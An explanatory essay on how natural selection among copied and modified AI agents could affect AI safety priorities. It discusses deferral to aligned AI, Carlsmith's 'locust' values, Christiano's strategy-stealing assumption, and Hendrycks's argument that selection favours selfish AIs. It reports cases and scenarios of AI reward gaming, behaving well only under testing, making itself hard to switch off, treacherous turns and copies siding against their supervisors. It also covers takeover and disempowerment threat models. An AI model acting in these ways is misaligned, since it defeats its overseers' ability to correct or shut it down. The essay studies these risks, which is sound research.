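# How concern about long-run selection reorders AI safety priorities

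## What selection among AI agents is and which priorities it could change

Selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies or gain more resources become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. Biologists developed the idea for living things, but it applies to anything that is passed on with changes, such as software, business methods or songs. More recently, it could also apply to AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Companies copy and modify these agents and drop the unprofitable ones. If that continues for long enough, most agents in use may have traits that helped them spread, including some that no developer wanted.

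AI safety research has mostly focused on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A laboratory can work on alignment one model at a time, but selection acts on a whole population over many rounds of copying, so it could in principle undo good work on individual models. Researchers disagree about whether it will, how soon, and whether anyone can do anything useful about it today. The answers affect where limited money and talent should go.

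### The three conditions

Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist, reduced natural selection to three conditions. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), they must resemble the earlier members they descend from (heredity), and some variants must leave more descendants than others (differential reproduction). None of these conditions requires genes, so natural selection can act on anything that meets all three.

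AI systems can pass on their traits through several routes. The most obvious is copying a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A developer can copy weights exactly, and training a copy a little further on new data produces a variant that shares almost everything with its parent. People can also copy prompts, the written instructions that set a model's role, from one agent to another. They can do the same with the code around the model, which gives it tools, memory and permissions. A company that trains a new model on an old model's outputs passes on some of the old model's behaviour without copying any file. A group of AI systems linked by descent through any of these routes is a lineage.

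Deployment and funding make some AI models reproduce more than others. A model that attracts customers runs in more copies, its revenue helps pay for a successor, and rivals imitate it. A model that loses its customers may have no successor. Selection depends only on how many descendants a system leaves, and an agent can leave many because it is useful, because it merely looks useful, or because it is awkward to switch off.

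Some AI development already closely resembles evolution. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) lists examples, including agents that reward or deploy themselves and evolutionary searches over prompts and models, in which software generates many variants, scores them and builds the next round from the best.

The geneticist George Price wrote down an equation that covers all such cases, biological or not:

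change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·d) / w̄

Here z is how much of a trait a system has, w is the number of successors it leaves, w̄ is the average of w across the population, and d is the difference in the trait between a system and its successors. The first term measures selection and is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term measures changes to the trait between parent and offspring. In animals these come mostly from mutation, which is undirected. In AI they also come from redesign and retraining, so the second term can be large, and developers can use it to counter selection. Much of the disagreement about AI selection is over which term will dominate.

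The second term can also speed up change. In its press release about the paper, Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research said that AI systems will be able to inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without the wait for a lucky mutation.

### A worked example

Suppose that 0.1% of all running agents belong to a variant whose numbers grow 1% faster per generation than everyone else's. The variant starts with one agent for every 999 others, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.01. It makes up half the population when the ratio reaches one to one, which takes n generations, where 1.01ⁿ = 999. This gives n = ln 999 / ln 1.01, or about 694 generations. With a 10% advantage, it takes about 73.

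This growth is easy to miss early on. After 347 generations, halfway through, the variant still makes up only about 3% of the population.

The calculation measures time in generations, or rounds of copying. Selection acts once per generation, so the calendar time depends entirely on how long a generation lasts. The generation lengths below are only illustrations.

| Length of one generation | Time to reach half with a 1% advantage | Time to reach half with a 10% advantage |
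|---|---|---|
| 25 years (people) | about 17,000 years | about 1,800 years |
| 6 months (a new model release) | about 350 years | about 36 years |
| 1 day (a retrained or reconfigured agent) | just under 2 years | about 10 weeks |
| 1 hour (an automated search over prompts) | about 29 days | about 3 days |

A large model takes months to train, while an agent's prompt can change several times in an hour. Selection may therefore change prompts and agent code substantially before it has much effect on the weights of the largest models. If AI systems take over designing their successors, that difference in speed could disappear.

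The example leaves out chance, which matters while a variant is rare. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes the Moran process, a standard model of selection in a finite population. At each step, one individual dies at random and a newborn takes its place, with fitter individuals more likely to be the parent. In a large population, a single copy with a 1% advantage has only about a 1% chance of ever taking over, while a thousand copies are almost certain to. A harmful variant is therefore much more likely to die out by chance, and much easier to remove, while only a few copies exist.

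It also assumes that nobody intervenes. Developers who find and repair 1% of the variant's copies in every generation stop its spread, because 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1. Against a 10% advantage, they would have to repair about 9%. Repairing that many copies is fairly easy if the trait is visible and the agents' owners want it gone, but much harder if the trait is hidden or is the reason customers chose the product.

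### Who selects, and what good values cost

Müller and colleagues distinguish two kinds of scenario. In "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In "ecosystem" scenarios, an open environment determines which systems reproduce, and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception there, since these appear reliably in digital evolution experiments even when the replicating programs are very simple.

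Breeding does not guarantee a good result either. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks they overstate how near the danger is. They argue that breeders of complex AI can judge a system only by its outward behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. The two settings are also hard to separate in practice, since a company may choose its base model carefully while thousands of users copy and alter the agents they build on it. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but doubt that regulators can apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

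Either setting becomes a safety problem when there is an alignment tax, meaning that a system is at a competitive disadvantage because it is aligned or holds good values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who gave the talk *Can goodness compete?* in July 2025, divides this tax into two parts. One comes from the technical difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the intended goal at all, and better methods could reduce it. The other comes from the content of the values. For example, an agent that refuses to lie has fewer options than one that will lie, however skilfully its developers trained it.

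Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways competition can go wrong, which have different remedies. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every party worse off than an agreement they could have made. Two states in an arms race, for example, would both prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. The remedy is coordination, which is often hard to achieve, though every party has a reason to want it.

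The harder case is that the strategy-stealing assumption fails. This assumption, named by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that agents with good values can copy any rival's way of gaining power and so have no inherent disadvantage. Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such a locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something else could not do the same without giving up what it was competing for, and it would have little to offer the locust in return for restraint.

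Researchers can compare problems by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little is being done about them) and tractability (how much extra work would help). Even an enormous problem can be a poor use of the next researcher's time if nobody knows what to do about it or if later researchers will be far better placed to solve it.

### From Butler to Moloch

The worry predates computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and printed in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was advancing far faster than animals or plants. He saw that people did the selecting, with usefulness to man playing the part that natural selection plays in nature. At first he took comfort that machines depended on people to reproduce, a task that would "remain always in our hands". But he then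 wrote that machines might one day acquire reproductive organs, because human interest lay in that direction, and that machinery was already helping to make machinery. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and added that if this had become impossible, human servitude had already begun. The tone is half joking, but the letter describes both the breeder scenario and the human incentive that could end it.

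Unlike Butler, who offered an analogy, the economist Robin Hanson built a model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) of how a civilisation would behave at the edge of its expansion through space. He argued that we can work this out without knowing what the colonists want. In the model, colonists land at a star, grow, and send "seeds" to further stars, and whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it. The colonists have different values, act independently, and have been expanding for a very long time.

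If colonies at the front could keep pace with it while also growing in number, some could give up a little of that growth for extra speed, pull ahead and become the new front. This would continue until no growth was left to trade for speed. Frontier colonies end up with the strategy that maximises what Hanson writes as x/T, the distance between colonies divided by the time between generations, subject to each colony leaving at least one successor. On average, exactly one of the seeds from a star survives to settle another. Colonists who preferred to stay and enjoy what they had built would not be at the front. Hanson expected very few colonists to remain far behind it either, and those few would be hurrying to catch up.

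Hanson presented his assumptions as one reasonable set among several, and his result depends heavily on them. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, emphasises the length of the jumps. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection can act over many generations. A civilisation that settled distant targets directly would pass through few generations, leaving selection much less to act on. The growth-rate example illustrates the same point. Hanson (2008) later wrote that which "personalities" prevail at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

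In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagined a future in which people can run their minds as software and copy them. In one scenario, the copies hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, because those who keep performing the functions themselves are less efficient. Eventually the economy is rich and busy, but nobody in it is conscious. In the other scenario, consciousness survives but play, love and art do not, because those who spend all their time on drudgery leave more descendants. Bostrom did not predict either outcome, but he argued that past progress gives little reason to expect evolution to lead to good outcomes in the future.

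Bostrom used the word "eudaemonic" for agents that keep consciousness and interests of their own. He pointed out that they could lose without dying out, because their numbers might hold steady while their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards zero.

Bostrom considered two remedies. The first was to prevent purely competitive variants from arising. He judged this hopeless as a main strategy because error-correcting codes can prevent copying mistakes, but only freezing society could stop minds from changing as they learn, merge and grow. The second was to change the incentives, such as by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising the kinds of minds worth keeping. But a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, and selection would reappear among countries. He concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the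 highest level, could permanently control evolution. He did not recommend building one. A singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he called present policy "a separate question".

A decade later, *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, brought the idea to a wide online audience. Scott Alexander took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for traps in which competition for one thing pushes people to sacrifice everything else they value. Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn’t Won*, counts fourteen such scenarios in the essay. In one, fishermen fail to agree on filters that would benefit them all, because they cannot punish anyone who doesn't use one. In another, rats struggle permanently for food, and only those that do nothing but compete and consume survive.

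Carlsmith complains that the essay treats two problems as one, and these cases support him. Every fisherman would gain from an enforceable agreement, so theirs is a case of negative-sum competition. But a rat that cares only for eating and breeding loses nothing it values when the other rats disappear, and a treaty to protect their pastimes would hold it back. Better bargaining may be enough to deal with AI selection if it mostly resembles the fishery, but if it resembles the rats, somebody has to constrain competitors against their will, which is much more dangerous to attempt.

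### The practical question

Safety effort can go toward making individual systems trustworthy, through better training methods, tests for deception, and tools for inspecting a model's internals. It can also go toward setting the rules under which many systems compete. To do this, Müller and colleagues propose controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception is no longer an advantage.

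The two overlap, since a regulator who wants to penalise deceptive agents needs tests that detect deception, but they compete for the same people and funds. The choice between them depends largely on how much selection happens before, rather than after, the first AI systems that can do most work, including AI research, better than people. If few generations of agents precede these systems, selection may have little effect until capable machines can help manage it. If agents are already multiplying quickly when these systems arrive, the systems may themselves be products of the competition that people hoped they would manage.

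The main positions are these:

- Align the first systems, and leave long-run selection to be solved later by them or with their advice. This is deferral.
- Govern populations of agents now as well as aligning single systems, because less scrupulous agents may outcompete the aligned ones.
- Build rules and institutions that can last for centuries, since selection resumes wherever a rule lapses.
- Give AI agents legal personhood or property rights, so that they gain more from keeping the law than from breaking it.
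- Keep present priorities largely as they are, because people still decide which AI systems reproduce.
- Accept the outcome of competition or adapt to it, either because stopping it would be worse or because its winners may have value of their own.

These positions also affect the argument over whether to pause frontier AI or accelerate it. A pause would give institutions time to form, but agents already in use could keep copying, varying and competing during it.

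## The case for aligning the first systems and leaving selection to them

People who favour deferral think that researchers should start by aligning the first systems able to outperform people at most work, and that success would make long-run selection much easier to deal with. They can hold this view without thinking selection is harmless.

According to this argument, any rules written for populations of agents will stop mattering if the first systems are misaligned and strong enough to take control, because nobody will be left to enforce them. Aligned systems, on the other hand, could study selection faster and better than today's researchers, who have no population of highly capable agents to observe, so much of the theory and policy that people produce now might be redundant.

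Aligned AI could also act on what it learned. It could warn a government that a proposed rule would reward deceptive agents, or broker an agreement between two companies that both want to slow down but don't trust each other. Carlsmith, who worries about selection more than most, still sees some hope that better technology will make this kind of coordination much easier.

The handover could be gradual. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano, then at OpenAI, described people progressively handing decisions to AI systems. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an aligned system could do better on every count. Such a system might even increase people's effective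 control over events they handle badly on their own.

The essay responds to "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper about how people could lose influence without a takeover, as AI replaces them step by step in the economy, state and culture. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that aligning individual systems will not prevent this. But the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, grants part of the case for deferral. He accepts a point he credits to the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others, that agents aligned to one person or organisation will eventually start working on the problem themselves. He also describes work on gradual disempowerment as much less "shovel-ready" than work on treacherous turns, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop.

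A blunter argument for deferral came up in the online discussion of that paper. If an AI that matches people at all intellectual work cannot solve the problem, or even notice it, then people could not have solved it either. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the first systems will match people at all intellectual work. Companies train AI to do what customers pay for, so these systems might be superb at software but poor at foreseeing how institutions change over decades. People would then face very fast selection with AI advisers that were bad at that subject.

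### Why good values might keep their share

Deferral also assumes that agents with good values will not lose too much influence while everyone waits for answers. The main argument for this is in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

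Christiano imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. He asks whether humans can expect to decide how 99% of the universe's resources are eventually used. His argument, which he takes from Jessica Taylor, has four steps:

1. Divide the human side into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI.
2. Whatever the AI does to gain influence, each group can do something equivalent.
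3. All one hundred parties are then in the same position, so each can expect a hundredth of the final influence.
4. Together, the human groups can expect 99%.

The second step is the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano states it in terms of "flexible" influence, such as money or computing power, which people can acquire now and decide how to use later. He needs this qualification because humans do not yet know what they want from the distant future. An AI that only wants to make paperclips already knows what it wants, but it still needs energy, factories and money first. An aligned AI can acquire these in the same way and keep them for its owners.

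He also concentrates on resources because he thinks the long-run outcome depends on what is physically possible and how much weight each set of preferences carries. People can do little about what is possible, since that depends mostly on distant stars. Expanding sooner would bring more stars within reach, but present decisions change the date by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. This reasoning applies to the total resources available, not to how rivals divide them. A lone civilisation would lose almost nothing by waiting twenty years, but it could lose a great deal if somebody else launches first, as in Hanson's model of the frontier.

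The assumption claims only that a strategy as good as a rival's is available from the start, so it does not recommend waiting to see what the rival does and then copying it. One commenter imagined a gunfighter who plans to steal his opponent's strategy, discovers that it is to shoot first, and dies. The reply was that he could have used an equally good strategy from the start. The assumption also favours majorities, because a large group can copy a small group's strategy of cooperating with people who share its values, but a small group gains much less by copying a large one's. If agents with good values ever became a minority, they could no longer rely on the argument.

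Rohin Shah, another reader, found it hard to see how the world would reach the 99% starting point. He expected unaligned AI to get most of the resources if people deployed the systems without solving alignment. The argument is therefore reassuring about selection only once alignment has largely succeeded, and supporters of deferral already say alignment should come first.

### The exceptions Christiano lists

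Christiano regards the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways in which it could fail. These are the ones that bear most directly on selection:

| Exception | How it disadvantages good values | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | Only people whose goals suit unaligned AI can use the smartest systems | The most important exception |
| Values drift between generations | Each generation replaces some of the values of the last | Important in history, but about ten times less worrying than other kinds of drift |
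| Institutions pursue their own aims | Some values, such as hitting short-term targets, may make institutions more effective | A real problem, but a smaller one than AI alignment |
| Humans are fragile | A rival can threaten people with a plague or wreck the ecosystems they need | Manageable in the extreme by storing people and reviving them later |
| Humans are open to manipulation | A rival can change what an AI's owner wants | Easier to defend against, but people may refuse to cut themselves off from one another |
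| Some values are easier to spread | Simple ideologies may persuade more people than subtle ones | More important than fragility, because it matters before powerful AI arrives |
| Bargaining favours some values | A small group can make threats that a large one cannot copy | Uncertain, but possibly a big deal |
| Some agents are reckless | They can use productive technologies that risk destroying the world | Worse if there are many such agents |

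Christiano illustrates the bargaining problem with a world in which 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of everything. The 99% cannot gain from making the same threat, because they already have far more than half and would lose it all.

People also care about many things besides their influence on the distant future, while an unaligned AI might care about little else. Christiano thought this might give such an AI a one-time advantage, after which the argument would hold as before. Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in the essay's comments, replied that even a one-time advantage could lead to the loss of much of the universe's potential value.

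Wei Dai's main objection is that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, which unaligned rivals can exploit. Christiano replied that the AI he has in mind follows what its user would want on reflection, which includes gaining flexible influence and staying in control of it. Wei Dai pointed out that this differs from an older idea of safe AI, under which people can always switch the system off, because an AI that serves its user's reflective preferences might conclude that the user really wants it to keep running. Christiano answered that such a system would count the wish to stay in control among those preferences, and that a well-calibrated one would be right about them on average.

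Neither of them settled the matter, and it complicates the case for leaving selection to the first systems. An AI that has to match ruthless rivals needs freedom to act on plans its owner cannot follow. The more of that freedom it has, the more its owner depends on the AI's interpretation of what the owner wants.

### Rivals that nobody can bargain with

Carlsmith tests the assumption under favourable conditions, supposing that technical alignment works and asking whether good values could still lose. He separates work from the values that direct it and from the things those values protect. When a parent hires a guard to protect their children, the parent supplies the values and the guard does the work. Similarly, AI systems could earn money and fight wars for human purposes even if human labour became worthless. Carlsmith finds this picture strange in many ways, but deferral depends on something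 like it.

Good values would then do reasonably well against most rivals. Suppose two civilisations both want the same group of galaxies, and a race would burn 30% of the resources there before they split the rest equally. Each would end up with 35%. If they agreed to go slowly, each would get 50%. The race is a negative-sum competition, so both sides would welcome an adviser that could design the agreement and check that the other side was keeping it. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such losses.

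But if one of the two has locust-like values, the burnt 30% is part of what it wanted, so it gains nothing by agreeing to slow down. The same applies to an arms race, because Carlsmith's locusts enjoy building weapons. A locust that expected to lose a war might settle for a smaller territory, but it would still burn whatever it received.

Setting a good example does not help either. Refusing to join a destructive race can be admirable when others may follow, but Carlsmith compares cooperating with locusts to cooperating with a program that always defects. Much of what aligned AI has to offer is better advice and more trustworthy treaties, which do not resolve a conflict with such an opponent.

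Somebody has to stop such agents from arising, or keep them from growing strong enough to matter. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating them and enforced limits on reproduction, space settlement, technology or military power. He finds these controls frightening, and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. The controls might lead to tyranny or stagnation, and whoever ran them would also have to prevent competition inside their own system. Even so, he concludes that the best futures probably require considerable constraint, at least on locusts, though he leaves open how bad a fully competitive world would be.

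If he is right, advice from aligned AI would not be enough to solve long-run selection. Someone would also need the power to act on that advice, and would have to hold it before the locusts grew strong.

### Smaller disadvantages

Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith lists several other ways good values could carry an alignment tax even after researchers solve the technical problem.

The most familiar competitive disadvantage is moral constraint, such as a refusal to lie. The most competitive methods may also be bad in themselves, because they involve exploitation, suffering or tyranny. People sometimes reply that liberal economies have done better than dictatorships, but Carlsmith points out that this record covers about a hundred years and a small part of the range of possible political systems.

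Those with good values may also be committed to protecting fragile biological humans, whom opponents could threaten. He agrees with Christiano on this point and on asymmetric persuasion.

Agents are also at a disadvantage if they reflect before acting or care what their successors value. Reflection takes time, and a reflective agent may discover that a profitable strategy is wrong. A less reflective agent uses the strategy, even if it would be horrified on closer examination. Checking successors' values takes resources, which an agent that does not mind what its copies turn into can use for other things. That agent has an advantage in selection even if it has no desire to grow, so selection favours lineages in which no one protects the values being passed on.

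Carlsmith admits that the argument is slightly unfair, since he can search through all possible value systems for one that beats his own. Moral scruples or the need to protect weak dependants might hold back a bad agent too, and real competition may never produce a locust. He also doubts that agents can be ranked from least to most competitive. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and values may form similar loops.

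He still worries because a full locust need not appear all at once. Agents that start to value money, growth or power for their own sake may gain a slight advantage, and their successors may gain another. Selection could move a population toward that extreme long before anyone met a pure case. In the question session, he accepted that the same measures would have to apply to these intermediate cases, where it is harder to decide what to forbid.

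### How much unrestrained locusts would cost

Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, where he works on technical AI safety and security, commented on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He estimated an 80% chance that space conflict favours the defender in most respects. On that view, doing nothing about locusts would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value in expectation.

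By defence dominance, Greenblatt means that whoever reaches resources first can cheaply keep others from taking them. The 20% follows if locusts do no damage where this holds and take everything where it does not:

expected loss = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100% = 20%

The usual argument for defence dominance is that anyone already settled around a star can defend it with a small share of their resources, while an attacker has to send far more across enormous distances. The counterargument in the same thread is that the most efficient structures in space might be large, soft targets that cannot dodge, so defenders would have to choose between efficiency and safety. Carlsmith is struck by how confidently people tell him that space war favours the defender. The 80% figure is a judgement, not the output of a model.

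The figure also covers only one danger, and Greenblatt named two others that he thought might destroy a comparable amount of value unless people take serious precautions. The first is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys everything it reaches. He put the chance that agents in our universe could trigger it at around 40%. If they can, a tiny group could destroy everything, and others could not protect themselves by defending their own territory. The second is a race to launch space probes, which would favor whoever spends the least time thinking before launching.

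Greenblatt is therefore more concerned than a reader might infer from the 20% figure. He agreed with Carlsmith that serious precautions would be necessary wherever defence is not dominant, and while people are unsure whether it is. Losing a fifth of the future would also be enormously bad.

Defence dominance limits what locusts can seize later, but it also creates a problem for deferral. If the first to arrive can hold a place indefinitely, the first division of territory may be permanent, which makes it more important who gets there first. Another commenter noted that it would also protect cruel regimes, since nobody could fight a just war to end them. The physics behind defence dominance has little bearing on competition on Earth, where agents are close together and share markets, networks and data centres.

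### Would people ask for advice, and take it?

The sharpest dispute about deferral was in the comments on the post announcing the gradual disempowerment paper, where Greenblatt argued that the problem would not be existential if each AI reliably did what its own user wanted. People would ask their AIs what would happen under various ways of running companies and governments. If the AIs predicted that humans would lose all power under one of them, people would choose another.

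Greenblatt's argument did not rely on altruism. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power, and they can vote or sue if an organisation starts to escape their control. He found it plausible that some people would deceive the rest and seize control with AI. But he could not believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice before the organisations they ran had deluded them.

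Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper, thought this overstated how much control such people have even now. In his experience, chief executives and prime ministers largely serve the institutions they lead, which reward them with money and status. He also doubted that people could act on good advice. He imagined a law-abiding AI that politely tells its user that society is on course for disempowerment and that government needs massive reform. The AI then explains that it cannot help to destabilise the government, and offers some mental health advice. He did not think anyone was seriously trying to build AI systems aligned to individual people.

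Another critic argued that consultation would be too slow, because when AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for its human managers to decide will lose to one that doesn't. Greenblatt replied that he didn't object to AI making the decisions, but cared about who ultimately got to spend the profits.

The critic then offered a simple model in which two teams of humans and AI compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. The critic predicted that Team A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

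Greenblatt changed the model so that Team B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power just as A's does, then use what it gains as its humans wish. B then wins almost half the time. If alignment is unsolved, B might spend an extra month on safety, with a 50% chance of success. It can still win after that delay only if it starts more than a month ahead, which happens in two cases out of six. Its chance of winning with humans still in control is therefore 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six. That is a third of its original chance, but the reduction happens only once.

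Greenblatt identified the main disagreement as whether the alignment tax is one-time, as he expects, or permanent, as the critic expects. The difference matters under selection because a permanent tax compounds. Suppose two equal lineages compete, and one gives up 10% of its resources once to make itself safe. It then has 47% of the total, and keeps that share if both grow at the same rate. If it instead grows 1% more slowly in every generation, its share falls to about 0.1% after 694 generations.

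The two sides also had different outcomes in mind. Greenblatt defended the claim that some humans would keep control, and accepted that most people might lose their jobs and many might die in conflicts. He argued that keeping everyone alive would be cheap, since feeding humanity costs about 1% of world output. Another commenter replied that keeping people as comfortable as they are today costs far more than feeding them. A country that supported its whole population might then lose to one that spent everything on power, much as Bostrom expected selection to reappear among states.

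Greenblatt is more persuasive on whether anyone would ask for advice, since it is easy to get and rulers have strong selfish reasons to want it. Kulveit's doubts are more persuasive for problems that no single recipient of advice can solve alone, and Greenblatt allowed that his reasoning might not cover problems that require coordination. He also found it more plausible that values would drift, unless people kept making substantial sacrifices to prevent it, than that humans would lose power in the way the paper describes. That is a large concession about long-run selection, because rulers could keep their formal control while the values behind it changed.

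### What deferral needs

Deferral works only if four things go right: alignment holds, people seek advice and follow it, they can still act when the advice arrives, and nobody has irreversibly divided resources in the meantime. If each had an independent 80% chance, all four would hold about 41% of the time. The real chances are unknown, and the conditions are surely linked, since an AI that people can trust also makes good advice more likely. If deferral failed, that would not mean governing selection early would have worked.

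Alignment has to last through many successors. In the same exchange, the critic of Greenblatt's position imagined an AI telling its owners that it could build a successor that would beat their rivals, but that the successor would have only a 90% chance of being aligned. Owners under pressure might accept. If they took this gamble ten times, the chance that every successor was aligned would fall to about 35%. Greenblatt's claim that the tax is one-time depends on aligned systems soon becoming good enough at aligning their successors to reduce this risk, and nobody has yet shown that they will.

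The advice must also arrive in time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility of dealing with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas it may be too late to stop a takeover or an AI-assisted coup once the danger is apparent. This is a good reason to put takeovers first. But an exponential process can be gradual without giving much warning. The variant with a 1% advantage in the earlier example makes up only about 3% of the population halfway through its rise. If each generation lasted a day, it would then reach half the population in under a year, and a legislature might take longer than that to pass a single law, even with an excellent adviser.

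Deferral works least well for irreversible decisions, because no later adviser can undo them. These could include launching probes that nobody can recall, or giving agents permanent claims to territory before anyone understands how those agents will compete. Such decisions could also lead to lock-in, where institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. A supporter of deferral therefore has reason to back some early limits on what companies and states can permanently claim or give away, while still leaving the design of a lasting settlement to aligned AI.

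## The case for governing AI populations as well as aligning single systems

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, the systems together could produce a result that no owner wanted. For example, two agents that faithfully serve rival companies can lead both into a lawsuit that costs more than the amount in dispute. Some researchers therefore want to start governing populations of agents now, alongside work on alignment, instead of leaving the task to the first systems.

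In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that steering each AI agent is not the same as steering the system the agents form. He compares this to a problem governments already have. In 2010, the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat, even though both agencies were doing their jobs.

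### Hendrycks's argument from selection

His main argument has two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Dan Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will tend to be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and warns that such AIs could expand their influence in ways people cannot reverse.

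Hendrycks bases the first premise on Lewontin's three conditions. He thinks AI systems meet them so easily that only the strength of selection is in doubt. Even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones, because developers reuse the designs and datasets that worked. He expects selection to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, differ widely and compete hard. Anyone who calls selection negligible, he writes, has to argue that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few agents and that competition will be weak.

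This asks too much of his critics. The selection term in Price's equation is zero for any trait that does not vary or does not affect how many successors a system leaves. A critic who showed that either is true of deceptiveness would not also have to show that AI develops slowly. The premise has to be defended for each trait separately, and Lewontin's conditions alone are not enough to do so.

Hendrycks expects competition to override what developers would prefer. He sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, since a company that picks the most competitive model is only doing what the market rewards. His historical evidence is the move away from programs like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Modern systems learn for themselves, which makes them more capable but much harder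 to understand, and developers adopted them anyway. This is good evidence that developers will give up a safety property for performance, but weaker evidence that selection favours selfishness, because a system can be opaque without working against anyone.

Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour "selfish" if it spreads the AI's own information, such as its code, at the expense of others. The AI need not intend this, just as a lion that kills another male's cubs does not intend to spread its genes. He imagines two AIs, one that is easy to switch off and another that has become part of a company's daily operations. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to survive. Similarly, an agent that can break the law undetected will sometimes profit where a law-abiding agent cannot.

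This definition of selfishness is very broad. It covers an AI that leaves a worker jobless, even if the AI has no concept of a worker, and an AI that helps people build a better successor that is harder to interpret. Selection could easily favour AIs that are selfish in this sense without favouring AIs that lie. Hendrycks accepts that seeking power or preserving oneself can sometimes reduce an agent's success, so his most alarming predictions depend on how often such behaviour increases it.

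### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Evolution has also produced vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours and worker ants that spend their lives serving the colony instead of reproducing. Hendrycks considers whether similar processes could make AIs kind to people and mostly doubts that they could.

| Source of cooperation | How it works | Why Hendrycks doubts it will protect people |
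|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Helpers expect repayment, or a good reputation | People will have little to offer AIs that are far more capable |
| Kinship | Helping relatives spreads genes the helper shares | AIs have much more in common with one another than with people |
| Group selection | Groups that cooperate beat groups that do not | Groups made up only of AIs will beat mixed groups once people add nothing |
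| Moral reasoning | Wiser agents work out that they should treat others well | Moral truths must exist, must be good for humans, and must actually motivate AIs |

According to a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping spreads when r × b > c, where r is how closely the helper and recipient are related, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is one half, so selection favours helping if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Between a person and an AI, r is practically zero, and no realistic benefit is large enough. Between two copies of the same model r is one, so selection favours helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. If anything, kinship would encourage copies to side with one another against their supervisors.

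The objection about reciprocity applies only later. People still own the data centres and pay for the electricity, so almost any agent today benefits from cooperating with them. This is a reason to set terms early, while people have something to bargain with.

### Three remedies and their limits

Hendrycks's first remedy is to give AIs better motivations by improving their training objectives, but agents find loopholes. One AI trained on a boat-racing game scored more points by circling the same three targets than it would have by finishing the course, even though it kept crashing and caught fire. An agent may also behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did when regulators measured their emissions. Selection makes this worse, because people shut down the bad agents they catch, which leaves those that escape detection.

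A well-designed objective could still be the wrong one. If developers had built advanced AI in the 1960s, they might have given it the prejudices of the time, and today's values probably have serious flaws too. Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament" as a partial answer. The AI would simulate delegates for different moral theories, in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to be right, and follow the bargain they reach. This would make the AI less likely to take any single theory to extremes.

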